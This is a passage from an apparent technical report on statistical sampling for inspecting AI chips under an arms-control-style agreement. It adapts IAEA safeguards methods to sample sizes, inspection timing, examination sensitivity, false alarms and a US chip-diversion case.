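The IAEA's manual compares the minimax solution with its formula and finds that they give nearly the same samples. For the fuel plant, the two methods give 479 and 470 checks in the first stratum, 477 and 475 in the second, and the same numbers in the other five. When the goal is small compared with everything on the list, the minimax sample is approximately

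*n*_k = *N*_k*x*_k × ln(1/*β*) / *M*.

Here *N*_k*x*_k is the total amount in the stratum. For chips, the amount is computing power, so inspectors should divide their checks between strata in proportion to it. The GB200s in the example make up 40% of the chips but 60% of the computing power, so they get 60% of the checks.

This formula does not include the cost of checking. The manual concludes that, once the inspectors have fixed *M* and *β*, cost plays no role in how the sample is divided among strata, even when some are more expensive to inspect than others. If inspectors saved money by checking fewer chips at a remote or awkward site, the owner could put the violation there, and extra checks at the convenient sites would not help.

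Favouring large, well-known data centres can distort the schedule in the same way. Suppose inspectors visit ten of the 50 sites each month but always include the five most prominent, leaving five visits for the other 45. Each of those 45 then has an 11% chance of a visit instead of 20%, so the owner uses one of them for the violation. Favouring the prominent sites would make sense only if they held more of the computing power, or if the other sites could not support the violation.

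For this reason, inspectors should judge a sampling plan by its result against the cheater's best choice, not by its average result. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) do this for used reactor fuel in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*. One plan they consider would almost certainly catch a state that removed one fuel pin from each of 384 assemblies, but they rate it at 13% because that is its chance of detection if the state instead removed 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies.

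The game assumes that the cheater knows the sampling plan but not the outcome of the draw. This is reasonable for an international agreement, because its members would negotiate the sampling rules. Under this assumption, inspectors lose nothing by publishing the formula, provided the draw stays unpredictable.

### How much warning the owner gets

Some warning is unavoidable, since inspectors need visas, transport and someone to let them in. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreements, many inspections required 24 hours' notice. According to Baker, states that also adopt an Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that the agency introduced after its failures in the early 1990s, accept two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. He recommends that chip inspections often come at short notice and at random times, to make cover-ups harder.

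The value of short notice depends on the violation. With a day's warning, an owner could bring in a few racks from a site that inspectors are not visiting and give the chips false serial numbers. Two hours would usually be too little time for that, but may be plenty to reinstall the required firmware on every chip in the building, since an owner can automate the work. Short notice therefore can't replace a permanent log of firmware versions.

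Unpredictable timing matters at least as much as short notice. Suppose an owner runs forbidden firmware for ten days of every month. If inspectors come on the first of each month, the owner can run it on other days. If they choose one random day in each month, they have a one in three chance of arriving during the violation. If their sample then gives a 90% chance of detection, they have a 30% chance of catching the owner each month and will almost certainly do so within a year.

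If inspectors visit once per calendar month, an owner visited on the third still knows that no other visit will come that month. Inspectors can prevent this by giving every day the same one in 30 chance of a visit, regardless of when they last visited. Any ten-day period then has a 29% chance of at least one visit, including the ten days after an inspection. The drawback is an uneven workload, with two visits in some weeks and none for two months at other times.

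In a short-notice random inspection, the IAEA combines random timing with a *mailbox declaration*. The operator of a plant regularly files a record of what has arrived, what has left and what is in stock, before knowing whether inspectors will come. Nobody can change the record once it is filed. Inspectors arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the plant with the record. For chips, a daily filing would fix the contents of the register each day, and inspectors could draw the sample from the latest filing as soon as they reached the site.

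A site may try to explain a missing chip by claiming that it is in transit. The hypothetical agreement in Baker's appendix limits how long a chip may spend between declared locations. It also sets a minimum holding period, which stops a site from claiming that it has just shipped a missing chip. Baker compares this rule with the IAEA's use of mailbox declarations. If the holding period is 30 days and a journey may take up to three, a chip can be in transit for at most three days out of every 33, or about 9% of the time. The owner can therefore excuse few of the missing chips in the sample, provided the visit is unpredictable. If the owner knows the date in advance, they can declare every missing chip to be in transit that day, and the holding period gives much less protection. In any case, inspectors should keep a selected chip in the sample while it is in transit and check it when it arrives.

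### "Periodic" audits in the US Chip Security Act

The United States is close to writing inspections of exported AI chips into law, though without any of these details. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. An early version of the bill published by the House Select Committee on China defined this only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. A draft posted by the House Rules Committee added a list of examples, beginning with "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site.

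The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 uses the same words. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not require audits to be random or at short notice, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who has no legal training, accepts that the word does not necessarily mean regular intervals, so the Commerce Department, which would enforce the Act, could probably still order unannounced audits.

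The objection is strongest for violations that an owner can reverse. The Act is mainly about smuggling, and a chip that an owner has sold abroad is hard to get back for an audit. So even a scheduled audit could find it missing, as long as the auditors choose the serial numbers at random on the day. But fixed dates would still give a smuggler time to prepare substitutes. If audits take place every January, an owner who sells chips in February has almost a year before the next one.

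A larger weakness is that the Act may not lead to inspections at all, because audits are one of about four options in the March text and the Commerce Department can choose another. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the alternatives as company statements and signals that chips send to show their location. The 28 June 2026 text, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted as an amendment, gives the department up to a year after the Act becomes law to require such a mechanism.

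The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). This was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was due within days, so the audit clause could still change.

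Rehman also points to a provision that would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. For random inspection, the lack of a requirement may matter more than the word "periodic". The department can order unannounced audits later if scheduled ones prove too weak, but without a complete list of chips its auditors would have nothing to draw a sample from.

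## Examining a chip, and allowing for fakes and missed alterations

Once inspectors have selected a chip and gained access to it, they have to decide whether it is in violation. The sample sizes so far are based on the assumption that they always get this right. In practice, they may accept a good fake or overlook a small alteration, so they need a larger sample to have the same chance of detecting a violation.

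### What inspectors check, and what a pass establishes

Inspectors first check the chip's identity. The quickest way is to compare the serial number on its label with the register. A match shows that a label with the right number is in the right place. If the chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer, inspectors can also send it a random number to sign. A valid signature shows that whatever produced it has access to the key.

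Next, inspectors confirm that the chip works by running a short program whose correct answer and normal running time they already know. A correct answer at full speed shows that a working processor of about the declared power is present, although it could be another chip of the same model. Inspectors should first disconnect the server from the network, then run the program from their own computer, so that no other machine can supply the answer.

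Inspectors then read the firmware version, the record of earlier versions and the log, including any fingerprints of weight snapshots. On an intact chip, these records show whether the required firmware has been running. An altered chip's log cannot be trusted, so this step depends on the physical examination.

To examine a chip, inspectors check the seals, look at the circuit board and the chip's package under magnification, and compare them with photographs from the factory. X-ray images can show some of the package's interior. Passing shows only that the chip has no alteration these methods can detect.

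Inspectors can do most of this at the data centre. A laboratory has better instruments, but someone could tamper with the chip on the way there, so both sides would seal the container and check the seal on arrival. Neither side would trust a laboratory run by the other, so both are more likely to accept a result from a neutral laboratory or one where their technicians work together.

In a GB200 rack, four AI chips share a tray with their ordinary processors and cooling, so sending one to a laboratory takes all four out of service. The most revealing examinations involve opening the package, which usually destroys the chip, so the parties to the agreement would have to decide who replaces it.

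Owners will also worry about secrets, and may want to move customers' work off a server and clear its memory before foreign inspectors connect anything to it. That is reasonable, but inspectors need to watch them do it, and to read the firmware state and log before anyone restarts the machine or installs software.

### Adding sensitivity to the formula

The *sensitivity* of an examination, *q*, is the chance that inspectors recognise a violating chip in the sample. If they overlook half the altered chips they examine, *q* is 0.5.

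Each check now has to succeed twice. The draw has to land on a violating chip, which happens with a chance of *D*/*N*, and the examination has to recognise it, which happens with a chance of *q*. The effective share of violating chips is therefore *qD*/*N*, and *n* checks miss them all with a chance of about (1 − *qD*/*N*)^*n*. Solving for the sample size gives

*n* = ln *β* / ln(1 − *qD*/*N*).

On a long register with 1% of chips in violation, a 90% chance of detection requires these samples:

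| Sensitivity (*q*) | Checks needed |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 230 |
| 0.9 | 255 |
| 0.5 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 2,302 |
| 0.01 | 23,025 |
| 0 | no sample is large enough |

Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the sample. At *q* = 0, inspectors cannot recognise a violating chip, so no sample is large enough, and the formula is undefined because it divides by ln 1, which is zero.

An inspector who overestimates *q* gets no warning, because a clean sample looks the same whatever the value of *q*. Suppose inspectors make 230 checks, believe that they would recognise every violating chip, and report a clean sample at 90% confidence. Their chance of detection was actually 68% if *q* is 0.5, and 21% if *q* is 0.1.

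For samples that are a large part of the register, the IAEA's shortcut is easier to adapt. Each violating chip now escapes with a chance of 1 − *qn*/*N*, so the sample size is the original answer divided by *q*:

*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)) / *q*.

For 14 altered chips on a register of one million, this gives about 152,000 checks at *q* = 1 and 303,000 at *q* = 0.5. At *q* = 0.1 it gives 1.5 million, which is more than the whole register. Even if inspectors examined every chip once, they would have a 23% chance (0.9^14) of missing all 14 altered ones, so their chance of detection could not exceed 77%. A weak examination therefore limits the chance of detecting a small violation, however many inspectors there are.

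The same examination has a different *q* for each violation. Reading serial numbers may reliably reveal an empty slot but be useless for finding a physically altered chip. Inspectors need to decide which violation the calculation covers before they choose *q*.

### The dummy servers

An American criminal case suggests how low the sensitivity of a label check can be. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors accuse three men of sending servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The release does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies the three as associated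 with Supermicro.

Prosecutors allege that the men staged thousands of dummy servers (non-working replicas) where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. The real servers had already gone to China. The manufacturer's own compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one of the accused and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies, then packed them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, according to the US Department of Justice.

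EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the August audit counted 2,107 servers. If all of them were dummies, as the allegations imply, the auditors counted every one and still detected nothing, so a larger sample could not have helped. Switching on any one of them would have exposed the problem, because the dummies did not work. Even if only a tenth of the servers had been dummies, testing 22 chosen at random would have given a 90% chance of finding one.

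This case is an imperfect test of label checks, because the alleged fraud also involved the auditors. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was off-site enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, and received photos and videos of the staged servers instead. Prosecutors also say that one of the accused arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases for data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). An honest auditor on site might have noticed that the replicas were odd. But a check that only matches stickers to a list will almost never detect a substitute with the right sticker, whoever carries it out.

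The case is still open. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

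Reports differ on Liaw's trial date. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the court had moved it from November 2026 to March 2027, but EconoTimes wrote on 1 December that he is due in court on 3 May 2027. The charges against the other two men remain allegations despite Sun's plea.

### When a second look helps

If an examination recognises only half the violating chips, repeating it can catch more of them. The probability that two examinations both miss a violating chip would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which raises *q* to 0.75, and a third examination would raise it to 0.875. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, meaning that missing an alteration once does not make the next examination more likely to miss it.

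Careless errors may be close to independent. If a tired technician overlooks a faint scratch, a colleague who doesn't know the first result may still see it. But if an alteration is under a layer that is opaque to the microscope, every technician who uses that microscope will miss it. An X-ray image might reveal it, so using a different method usually helps more than repeating the same one.

Even when errors are independent, inspectors often do better by checking new chips than by re-examining the same ones. On the register with 1% of chips in violation, examining 230 chips twice at *q* = 0.5 gives an 82% chance of detection, while examining 460 different chips once gives 90%. Repeating the examination makes sense mainly when reaching a chip takes much more effort than examining it.

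An error that affects every chip at once is more serious. Suppose inspectors set *q* at 0.5 because they think there is an even chance that the owner can alter chips in a way their examination cannot detect. If the owner can, the inspectors will miss every altered chip; otherwise, they will recognise every altered chip they examine. Their overall chance of detection is about 45% with 230 checks and just under 50% with 460. Examining the whole register would bring it to exactly 50%.

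The formula with *qD*/*N* gives 90% for 460 checks in this situation, which is far too high, because it assumes that each violating chip in the sample is a separate chance to detect a violation. The assumption also fails if an inspector is corrupt, since someone who ignores one fake will probably ignore the next. To guard against such errors, inspectors can use several methods that would not all fail for the same reason, and divide the chips among teams that work for different governments.

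### A quick test for many chips and a slow one for few

Nuclear inspectors rarely use their best measurement on every item they select. The IAEA classifies defects by how much of an item's declared material is missing: all or most of it in a *gross defect*, a substantial part in a *partial defect*, and only a small part in a *bias defect*. A quick reading with a portable instrument can reveal an empty can, but detecting that a few percent of the contents are gone may take chemical analysis of a sample in a laboratory.

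As with the half-emptied cans, a state that takes less from each can has to take from more of them. If a store holds 200 cans with 1.5 kg of plutonium each, a state that wants 8 kg can empty six cans or take 5% from each of 107. For a 90% chance of picking an affected can, inspectors need to check 63 cans if six were emptied, but only three if 107 lost 5%. They can therefore use the portable instrument on 63 cans and send material from three of those to the laboratory.

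The same approach works for AI chips if an altered chip is less useful to a cheating owner than a missing one. A missing chip can be used for a forbidden training run all day. An altered chip that stays in its rack may have to keep doing declared work, because the owner's customers expect results and inspectors may compare its output with its power use. If it can spend only a fifth of its time on the forbidden run, the owner needs five times as many altered chips as missing ones to do the same amount of training.

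In this example, the register lists one million GB200s, and the run of 10^26 operations over 740 days needs about 1,400 chips working full-time or 7,000 working a fifth of the time. We assume that the quick check, which covers identity and speed, detects 90% of missing or substituted chips but no altered ones, and that the laboratory detects half of the altered chips. These sensitivities are invented.

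| | Missing or substituted chips | Altered chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Goal number (*D*) | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| Examination | Identity and speed, on site | Physical, in a laboratory |
| Sensitivity (*q*) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sample for 90% detection | 1,826 | 658 |

Inspectors do the quick check on 1,826 chips and send a random 658 of them to the laboratory. A random part of a random sample is also a random sample, so the inspectors don't need a separate draw. If a chip outside the 658 looks odd during the quick check, it should go to the laboratory in addition to the 658, because swapping it for one of them would let the owner influence which chips the laboratory examines.

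Combining the two violations does not help the owner. With 700 missing chips and 3,500 altered ones, which together could complete the same run, the chance of escaping detection is about 32% for each violation and 10% overall. The IAEA's formula gives the same result for a cheater who takes material from several strata.

The plan depends heavily on the assumptions about each tier. If altered chips can work on the run full-time, their goal number falls to 1,400, and the laboratory has to examine 3,287 chips, more than the quick-check sample. If the owner has substitutes that always pass the quick check, only the laboratory can find them. Even if it recognised every substitute it received, its 658 examinations would give only a 60% chance of finding at least one of 1,400 substitutes. Some of the costly laboratory examinations therefore have to cover substitution as well as tampering.

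### How firmly can inspectors identify a chip?

An owner may be able to separate a label or a key from its chip. Nvidia's Confidential Compute system supplies the keys for remote attestation, but Nvidia did not design it to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access (Tee and Happel, 2026, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*).

Their alternative is to identify the chip by small, accidental manufacturing differences. A GPU contains many processing units that work in parallel. In the test program, one thread on each unit races to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so a record of the order over many rounds can serve as a fingerprint of the hardware. Unlike a cryptographic fingerprint, it comes out slightly different each time the program runs.

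The program starts from a number called a seed, which sets which threads take part and how long each one waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer or a trusted server would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A later check would use a seed that the owner has not seen, so the owner could not replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They then looked for the registered fingerprint closest to each later one, and repeated the analysis with different splits of the runs.

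A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. Most errors came from occasional runs that differed widely from other runs on the same chip. When Tee and Happel used the better match from two runs, they identified the right chip every time, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%. The second run helped because a bad run on a chip was usually followed by a good one, so the errors were at least partly independent.

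These re-identification rates are not the same as *q*. The comparison always picks the closest match among the 24 registered chips, so it would find a match even for an unregistered substitute. Inspectors would instead compare a chip with the record for its serial number and reject it if the difference was too large. The data suggest this could work, because fingerprints from different chips were generally further apart than those from the same chip. But the study gives no error rate for such a cutoff, and a strict one would reject some genuine chips.

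Checking a chip on site would be easier than checking it from a distant server. Inspectors know which chip they should be looking at, so they don't have to pick it out from millions. If the chip's server is disconnected from the network, they also know that the answer comes from that machine. In a remote check, an owner who found a way to compute the fingerprint faster could use the time saved to move the chip farther away without detection.

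The method needs much more testing before an agreement could rely on it. Tee and Happel list open questions about larger numbers of chips, transport, years of use and changes in temperature, and about whether someone could simulate a chip well enough to reproduce its fingerprint. For chips already in use, a record made after the sale cannot rule out that the owner had already swapped the chip.

### Has anyone measured *q* for altered chips?

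Tee and Happel tested no altered chips, so their study gives no estimate of sensitivity to tampering. An altered chip might well keep its fingerprint, since the silicon that produces the fingerprint could be unchanged.

To detect physical alteration, inspectors would rely mainly on tamper evidence. A seal or enclosure can show that someone opened a server after inspectors sealed it, but not whether someone altered it before then. It also has to survive normal maintenance, or staff will break it for innocent reasons. Inspectors will not have factory photographs for most chips already sold. Shavit's view that most hardware attacks would leave damage is an expert judgement. Neither his proposal nor Baker's relies on a measured detection rate for altered AI chips, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one.

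Measuring *q* would be fairly simple in principle. Engineers would alter some chips, mix them with untouched ones of the same age and model, and give them all to examiners who don't know which are which. If the examiners recognise all of 20 altered chips, *q* is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence. If they recognise ten, the 95% interval for *q* runs from about 0.27 to 0.73. For a register with 1% of chips in violation, that range means about 315 to 850 checks, and cautious inspectors would plan for the larger number.

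Such a trial measures *q* only for the alterations that the engineers tried. A state that has better equipment, or has studied the examination, might leave fewer marks. Inspectors could repeat the trial with new teams and methods and keep some of their own techniques secret, but they would still need to treat the result as an upper estimate of their sensitivity against the most capable owners.

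## Deciding what to do when a chip fails or cannot be found

Data centres always contain some chips that are broken, slow, recently replaced or running old firmware, and most of their owners have done nothing wrong. The sample sizes so far depend on the assumption that compliant chips never fail, which lets inspectors treat every failed chip as a detected violation. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) similarly sets the false alarm rate to zero for simplicity when it calculates how many satellites to inspect for nuclear warheads.

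### How often honest owners have failures

Most figures that operators publish count interruptions to training, not replaced chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, with hardware causing 78% of them. But a single bad server can cause many interruptions. Meta traced 37 of them, all involving wrong numerical results, to seven servers.

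Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days in a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s. Ten were GPU faults, a rate of about 13 per 100 chips a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a similar rate for the older H100 of one failure per 50,000 hours, or 17.5 per 100 chips a year. Operators could clear all ten of Lablup's GPU faults by restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

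Replacements seem to be much rarer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s for a year and counted 58 incidents. Only eight required new hardware, and only one of those required a new GPU. IBM fared worse, with hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month and many repairs by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Rates also change as operators learn. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%. Inspectors would do best to ask each owner for recent records, which large owners are likely to have. Meta, for example, tracks how often it swaps hardware in its AMD and Nvidia fleets, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

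For an inspection, the share of chips out of service at any one moment matters more than the yearly total. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that the GPU servers in an American research cluster with 1,168 GPUs were available 99.5% of the time. A randomly chosen chip would therefore have about a 0.5% chance of being in a server that was down.

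A chip that is switched on can also fail for innocent reasons. The faulty servers at Meta might give a wrong answer to the inspectors' test program, and Lablup's operators repeatedly set aside two servers that worked but had become slow. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists mismatched firmware as one cause of failures during training. Registers also lag behind events. If an owner replaces 5% of its chips each year and takes a week to record each replacement, about 0.1% of the register's entries are wrong on any given day.

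### Why one failure is weak evidence

Suppose that 0.1% of compliant chips fail the check. If inspectors check 2,302 chips, the chance that an honest owner has at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^2,302 ≈ 0.90.

When only 0.1% of the chips on a long register are in violation, inspectors need to sample about 2,300 to have a 90% chance of finding a violation. If inspections also raise false alarms on 0.1% of compliant chips, an honest owner's results will look exactly like those of a cheater with 0.1% of chips in violation and no false alarms. If any failure counts as proof of cheating, inspectors will accuse nine out of ten honest owners at that false alarm rate, and governments will soon stop taking the accusations seriously.

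With 230 checks, an honest owner has a 21% chance of at least one failure, so the number of failures is more informative than whether any occurred. An honest owner has an 18% chance of exactly one failure, and an owner with 1% of chips in violation has a 20% chance, so a single unexplained failure hardly favours either possibility. Exactly three failures are much more likely for the violator, at 22% compared with about 0.16% for an honest owner.

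### Allowing failures, drawing more chips or retesting

One remedy is to allow a fixed number of failures, *c*, known as the acceptance number. Inspectors act only if more than *c* chips fail. They then need a larger sample, because a violator can also have *c* failures without consequences. If a share *v* of a long register is in violation, the chance of missing the violation with *c* = 1 is

(1 − *v*)^*n* + *nv*(1 − *v*)^(*n* − 1).

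The first term is the chance of drawing no violating chips, and the second is the chance of drawing exactly one. For *v* = 1%, their sum falls below 10% at 388 checks. For *c* = 2, the sum also includes the chance of drawing exactly two, and it falls below 10% at 531 checks.

Another option is to draw more chips only after a failure. Inspectors might check 260 chips and stop if none fail. If one fails, they check another 200 and accept the result only if all of those pass. With an honest owner, this takes about 300 checks on average, fewer than the 388 needed under a fixed allowance of one failure. Inspectors have to plan this in advance. If they draw 230 chips and decide to continue only after seeing a failure, they need another 553 to keep the 90% guarantee, because the chance of a clean first sample has used up almost all of the permitted 10% risk. The first failure must also still count,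 or the second draw gives the owner another chance to pass.

Inspectors can instead keep the zero-failure rule but retest each failed chip with a more reliable method. Suppose, as an invented example, that the retest clears 95% of the compliant chips that failed and confirms 98% of the violating ones. The false alarm rate then drops from 0.1% to 0.005%, and the required sample grows only to 234 chips.

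The table compares these rules for a register with 1% of chips in violation and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The detection figures assume that only violating chips fail, so a violator can't gain by keeping the other chips in perfect order.

| Rule | Chips checked | Chance of catching the violator | Chance of accusing an honest owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any failure counts | 230 | 90% | 21% |
| One failure allowed, sample not enlarged | 230 | 67% | 2.3% |
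| One failure allowed | 388 | 90% | 5.8% |
| Two failures allowed | 531 | 90% | 1.7% |
| Second draw after one failure | 260 or 460 | 90% | 6.5% |
| Every failure retested | 234 | 90% | 1.2% |

Retesting is the best of these if a good second method exists. It adds very little work, since only about one in five inspections of an honest owner turns up a failure that needs retesting. Allowing some failures requires a much larger sample when violations are rare. On the register of four million chips with a goal of 10,300, inspectors would have to allow ten failures and check about 6,000 chips, instead of 893, to keep the chance of accusing an honest owner below 5%.

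The retest should do more than repeat the original check. Restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs, according to *Leto* (2026). So a second attempt may clear a temporary fault, but a dead chip will fail every time, and inspectors need to identify it physically or send it to a laboratory under seal. The retest also has to be strict enough, because if it wrongly clears half the violating chips, inspectors have to double the sample to 460.

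To reduce false alarms under the IAEA's 1982 manual, inspectors count a difference between their measurement and the operator's as a defect only if it exceeds four standard deviations of the measurement error. Measurement error alone produces a difference that large less than seven times in 100,000. Inspectors can therefore keep the zero-failure rule, which needs the fewest checks. A looser cutoff for matching a chip's hardware fingerprint could reduce false alarms in the same way, but it would also let more substitutes pass.

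Even if the inspection plan allows some failures, the owner should have to explain and correct each one. The US Food and Drug Administration takes this view when it inspects medical-device makers' records. Its *Sampling Plans* gives sample sizes of 72, 115 and 157 records for zero, one and two faulty records respectively, at 95% confidence and with a 5% limit on the share of faulty records. But it says that no violation is "acceptable" and that the larger samples only give a first idea of how common the problem is.

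### Chips the inspectors cannot examine

Suppose 1% of the chips on a long register are missing and inspectors select 230. The owner only has to explain why the two or three missing chips in the sample are unavailable that day, not why 1% of the stock is gone. The owner could say that one is broken, another is in transit, and a third is in a room that a customer has locked.

If inspectors accept such excuses, the chance of detection collapses:

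| Selected chips the inspectors will excuse | Chance of detection |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 3% |

Five excused chips are only about 2% of the sample. Drawing a substitute for each one barely helps, because the substitute is 99% likely to be a chip the owner can produce. The IAEA manual gives the same reason for not sampling only easy-to-reach items: a cheater would falsify the others.

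Counting every unavailable chip as a violation would be unfair to honest owners. If 0.5% of chips are in servers that are down, an honest owner has a 68% chance that at least one of the 230 selected chips is unavailable. A workable rule is to keep the chip in the sample, give the owner a deadline to produce it, and count it as a failure if inspectors still haven't examined it by then. If honest owners can produce 98% of their unavailable chips in time, the chance that an honest owner fails for this reason drops to about 2%.

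What the owner must do before the deadline depends on the excuse:

- **Broken:** The owner hands over the dead chip. Inspectors can still check its serial number, seals and package. If they can't read its log, they need a copy that the chip signed and sent to a trusted server earlier. Without one, the chip fails the log check, because otherwise an owner could destroy evidence by destroying the chip.
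- **In transit or returned for repair:** The carrier or manufacturer confirms where the chip is, and the manufacturer must not scrap it before inspectors have examined it.
- **Inaccessible:** The owner moves the customer's work and opens the room. Until then, the chip stays off, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require for any hardware whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify.

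A power outage can make every chip unavailable at once. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes several power events that made its entire fleet unusable. Inspectors who arrive during an outage should not count the visit as a completed inspection. They should secure the site and wait for power to return.

The owner's daily mailbox declaration should also list out-of-service chips, so that the owner can't invent a fault for a chip after the draw. An owner with 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are missing and 500 are broken, could put all 1,500 on that list. But inspectors can treat the list as a separate stratum and ask to see a few of the chips on it. Since two-thirds of the listed chips are missing, three random checks have a 96% chance of exposing the owner.

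### What one confirmed violation proves

A confirmed violating chip proves that the number of violating chips is not zero, but it doesn't show how many others there are or who is responsible. An employee might have stolen a missing chip, and a customer might have changed the firmware on a rented one. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings and attribution among the broader challenges for verifying AI agreements, although they think both may be manageable.

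Inspectors estimate the total number of violating chips by multiplying their share of the sample by the number of chips on the register. If one of 230 chips sampled from a register of 100,000 is in violation, the best estimate is 1/230 × 100,000, or about 435. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of about 22 to 2,050 chips. If these are GB200s, 2,050 would be enough for a two-year training run of 10^26 operations, but 22 would be far too few.

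Inspectors set the upper limit as they do for a clean sample, by finding the number of violating chips at which they would be unlikely to see as few failures as they did. Darby extended the exact calculation to samples that contain failures by adding the probabilities of every number of failures from zero to the number found. The IAEA manual uses an approximation for small stores. In its example, inspectors find two defects in a sample of 48 from a store of 360 items and conclude with 95% confidence that the store contains no more than 44 defects. The exact method gives a limit of 43.

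Inspectors should finish the sample even after they find a violation. The FDA lets its staff stop once they have seen too many faulty records, but notes that staff who stop early may be unable to report how common the fault is. If chip inspectors stopped at the first violating chip and it was the tenth they checked, they might conclude that 10% of the register was in violation.

A larger sample narrows the range. Suppose inspectors check another 2,000 chips and find nine more in violation, for a total of ten in 2,230. The best estimate is then about 450 violating chips, with a 90% interval of roughly 240 to 760. Inspectors should also examine every chip in the rack where they found the first violation, because violating chips may well be grouped together. They must leave these extra checks out of the estimate, because they chose that rack for its known violation.

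Record errors need a different test. Under the IAEA manual, inspectors project the mistakes they find onto the whole inventory and check whether the net effect differs clearly from zero. In its example, 16 mistakes give an estimated discrepancy of 212 kg of uranium in the direction that would benefit a diverter, but the uncertainty is ±368 kg, so the mistakes are no reason to suspect diversion. Honest mistakes in a chip register should also go in both directions. An unrecorded replacement, for instance, leaves one listed chip missing and one unlisted chip in its place. If inspectors find many missing chips and no unlisted ones, poor record-keeping is a less convincing explanation.

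Inspectors should move to a full count as soon as they confirm a fake or deliberately altered chip, or if the upper limit for missing chips stays above the goal number after a larger sample. Before counting, they should stop all chips from entering or leaving the owner's sites, so that nobody can show them the same chip twice. A full count of serial numbers can identify every missing chip, which no estimate can do, but it won't find altered chips or convincing fakes. For those, inspectors have to examine every chip with the slower method or keep the unexamined ones switched off.

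## Estimating the inspectors, money and computing time needed

The cost of inspections depends on how many chips inspectors check, how many sites they visit, and how much computing time owners lose while the inspectors work. The number of checks is the easiest to predict. It grows with the number of chips on the register only if the smallest violation inspectors want to catch stays the same size.

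### How the number of checks grows

In the binomial shortcut, *n* = ln *β* / ln(1 − *D*/*N*), the bottom line is almost equal to −*D*/*N* when *D* is a small part of *N*, so

*n* ≈ (*N*/*D*) × ln(1/*β*).

At 90% detection, ln(1/*β*) is 2.3. Even when 1% of chips are in violation, this simpler rule is only half a percent too high. If *D*, the number of chips a cheater needs to alter, stays the same, doubling the register doubles the number of checks. Halving *D* also doubles it. If *D* is a fixed percentage of *N*, the number of checks stays the same because *N*/*D* is constant.

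These are the exact sample sizes for 90% detection, assuming that inspectors recognise every violating chip:

| Chips on the register | *D* = 10,000 | *D* = 5,000 | *D* = 1% of the register |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 230 | 460 | 230 |
| 10 million | 2,302 | 4,603 | 230 |
| 100 million | 23,023 | 46,040 | 230 |

The last column stays low because the inspectors tolerate more cheating as the register grows. With 100 million chips on the register, 1% is a million chips. The workload for catching a forbidden training run grows as in the first two columns.

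### Two estimates from 2023

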